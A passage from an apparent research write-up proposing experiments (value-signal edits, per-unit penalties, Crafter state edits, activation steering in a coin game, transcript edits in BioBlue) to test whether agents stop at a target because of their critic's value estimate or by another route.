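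Even if the plateau and the stopping point move together, the value estimate may not cause the agent to stop, because the actor and the critic could each be responding to the displayed amount. The experimenter therefore also needs to change the value signal while leaving the displayed amount alone. The table shows what to expect from an agent that normally stops at five:

| Change | If the value signal controls stopping | If the agent responds to the amount by another route |
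|---|---|---|
| The input shows two units too few | Stops at 7 | Stops at 7 |
| The value signal keeps rising past 5 | Keeps taking units | Stops at 5 |
| The value signal levels off at 3 | Stops at 3, or becomes indifferent | Stops at 5 |

If a program searches with its critic, the experimenter can alter the critic's output. With a separate actor, this would have no effect after training, because the actor never receives that output. The experimenter would instead have to make the change in layers that the two networks share, if there are any.

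A small penalty for each unit would help with cases where the agent is indifferent to taking more. A threshold agent that keeps taking units past its target only because there is no penalty should stop when each one carries a penalty of 0.01, while an open-ended agent that values each unit at 1 should continue. The agents would need some training with the penalty, as they did in Metoyer's experiments.

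Crafter would be a good place to start. Naderi and colleagues edit the inventory, food and water that the agent perceives, but they use the edited states to test the critic. An experimenter could give the same states to the actor and record what it does. In the states just before the agent enters lava, one edit would raise the displayed food, water and energy to 9. Another would replace the late-game inventory with an early one, which usually raises the critic's estimate. If the agent turned away from the lava only after the first edit, its immediate needs would be a better explanation for entering the lava than its expectation of future achievements.

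The experimenter could run the coin game with a language model, telling it to collect exactly five coins. In a prompt where the model holds eight coins, the experimenter would set the activation along the value direction to its level when the model holds three and may take more. If the model then took another coin but still reported holding eight, the value signal would be affecting its choice without changing its count. Doing the same with a direction that encodes the number of coins would show whether the count affects the choice by another route.

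Editing the history may be more informative for the runaway behaviour in BioBlue. The experimenter could stop a run after the model has begun to overshoot, replace its recent additions in the transcript with zeros, and alter the random changes so that they account for the same current excess. A model that had been copying its own actions should then wait for the level to fall, while one that had come to treat more as better should keep adding.
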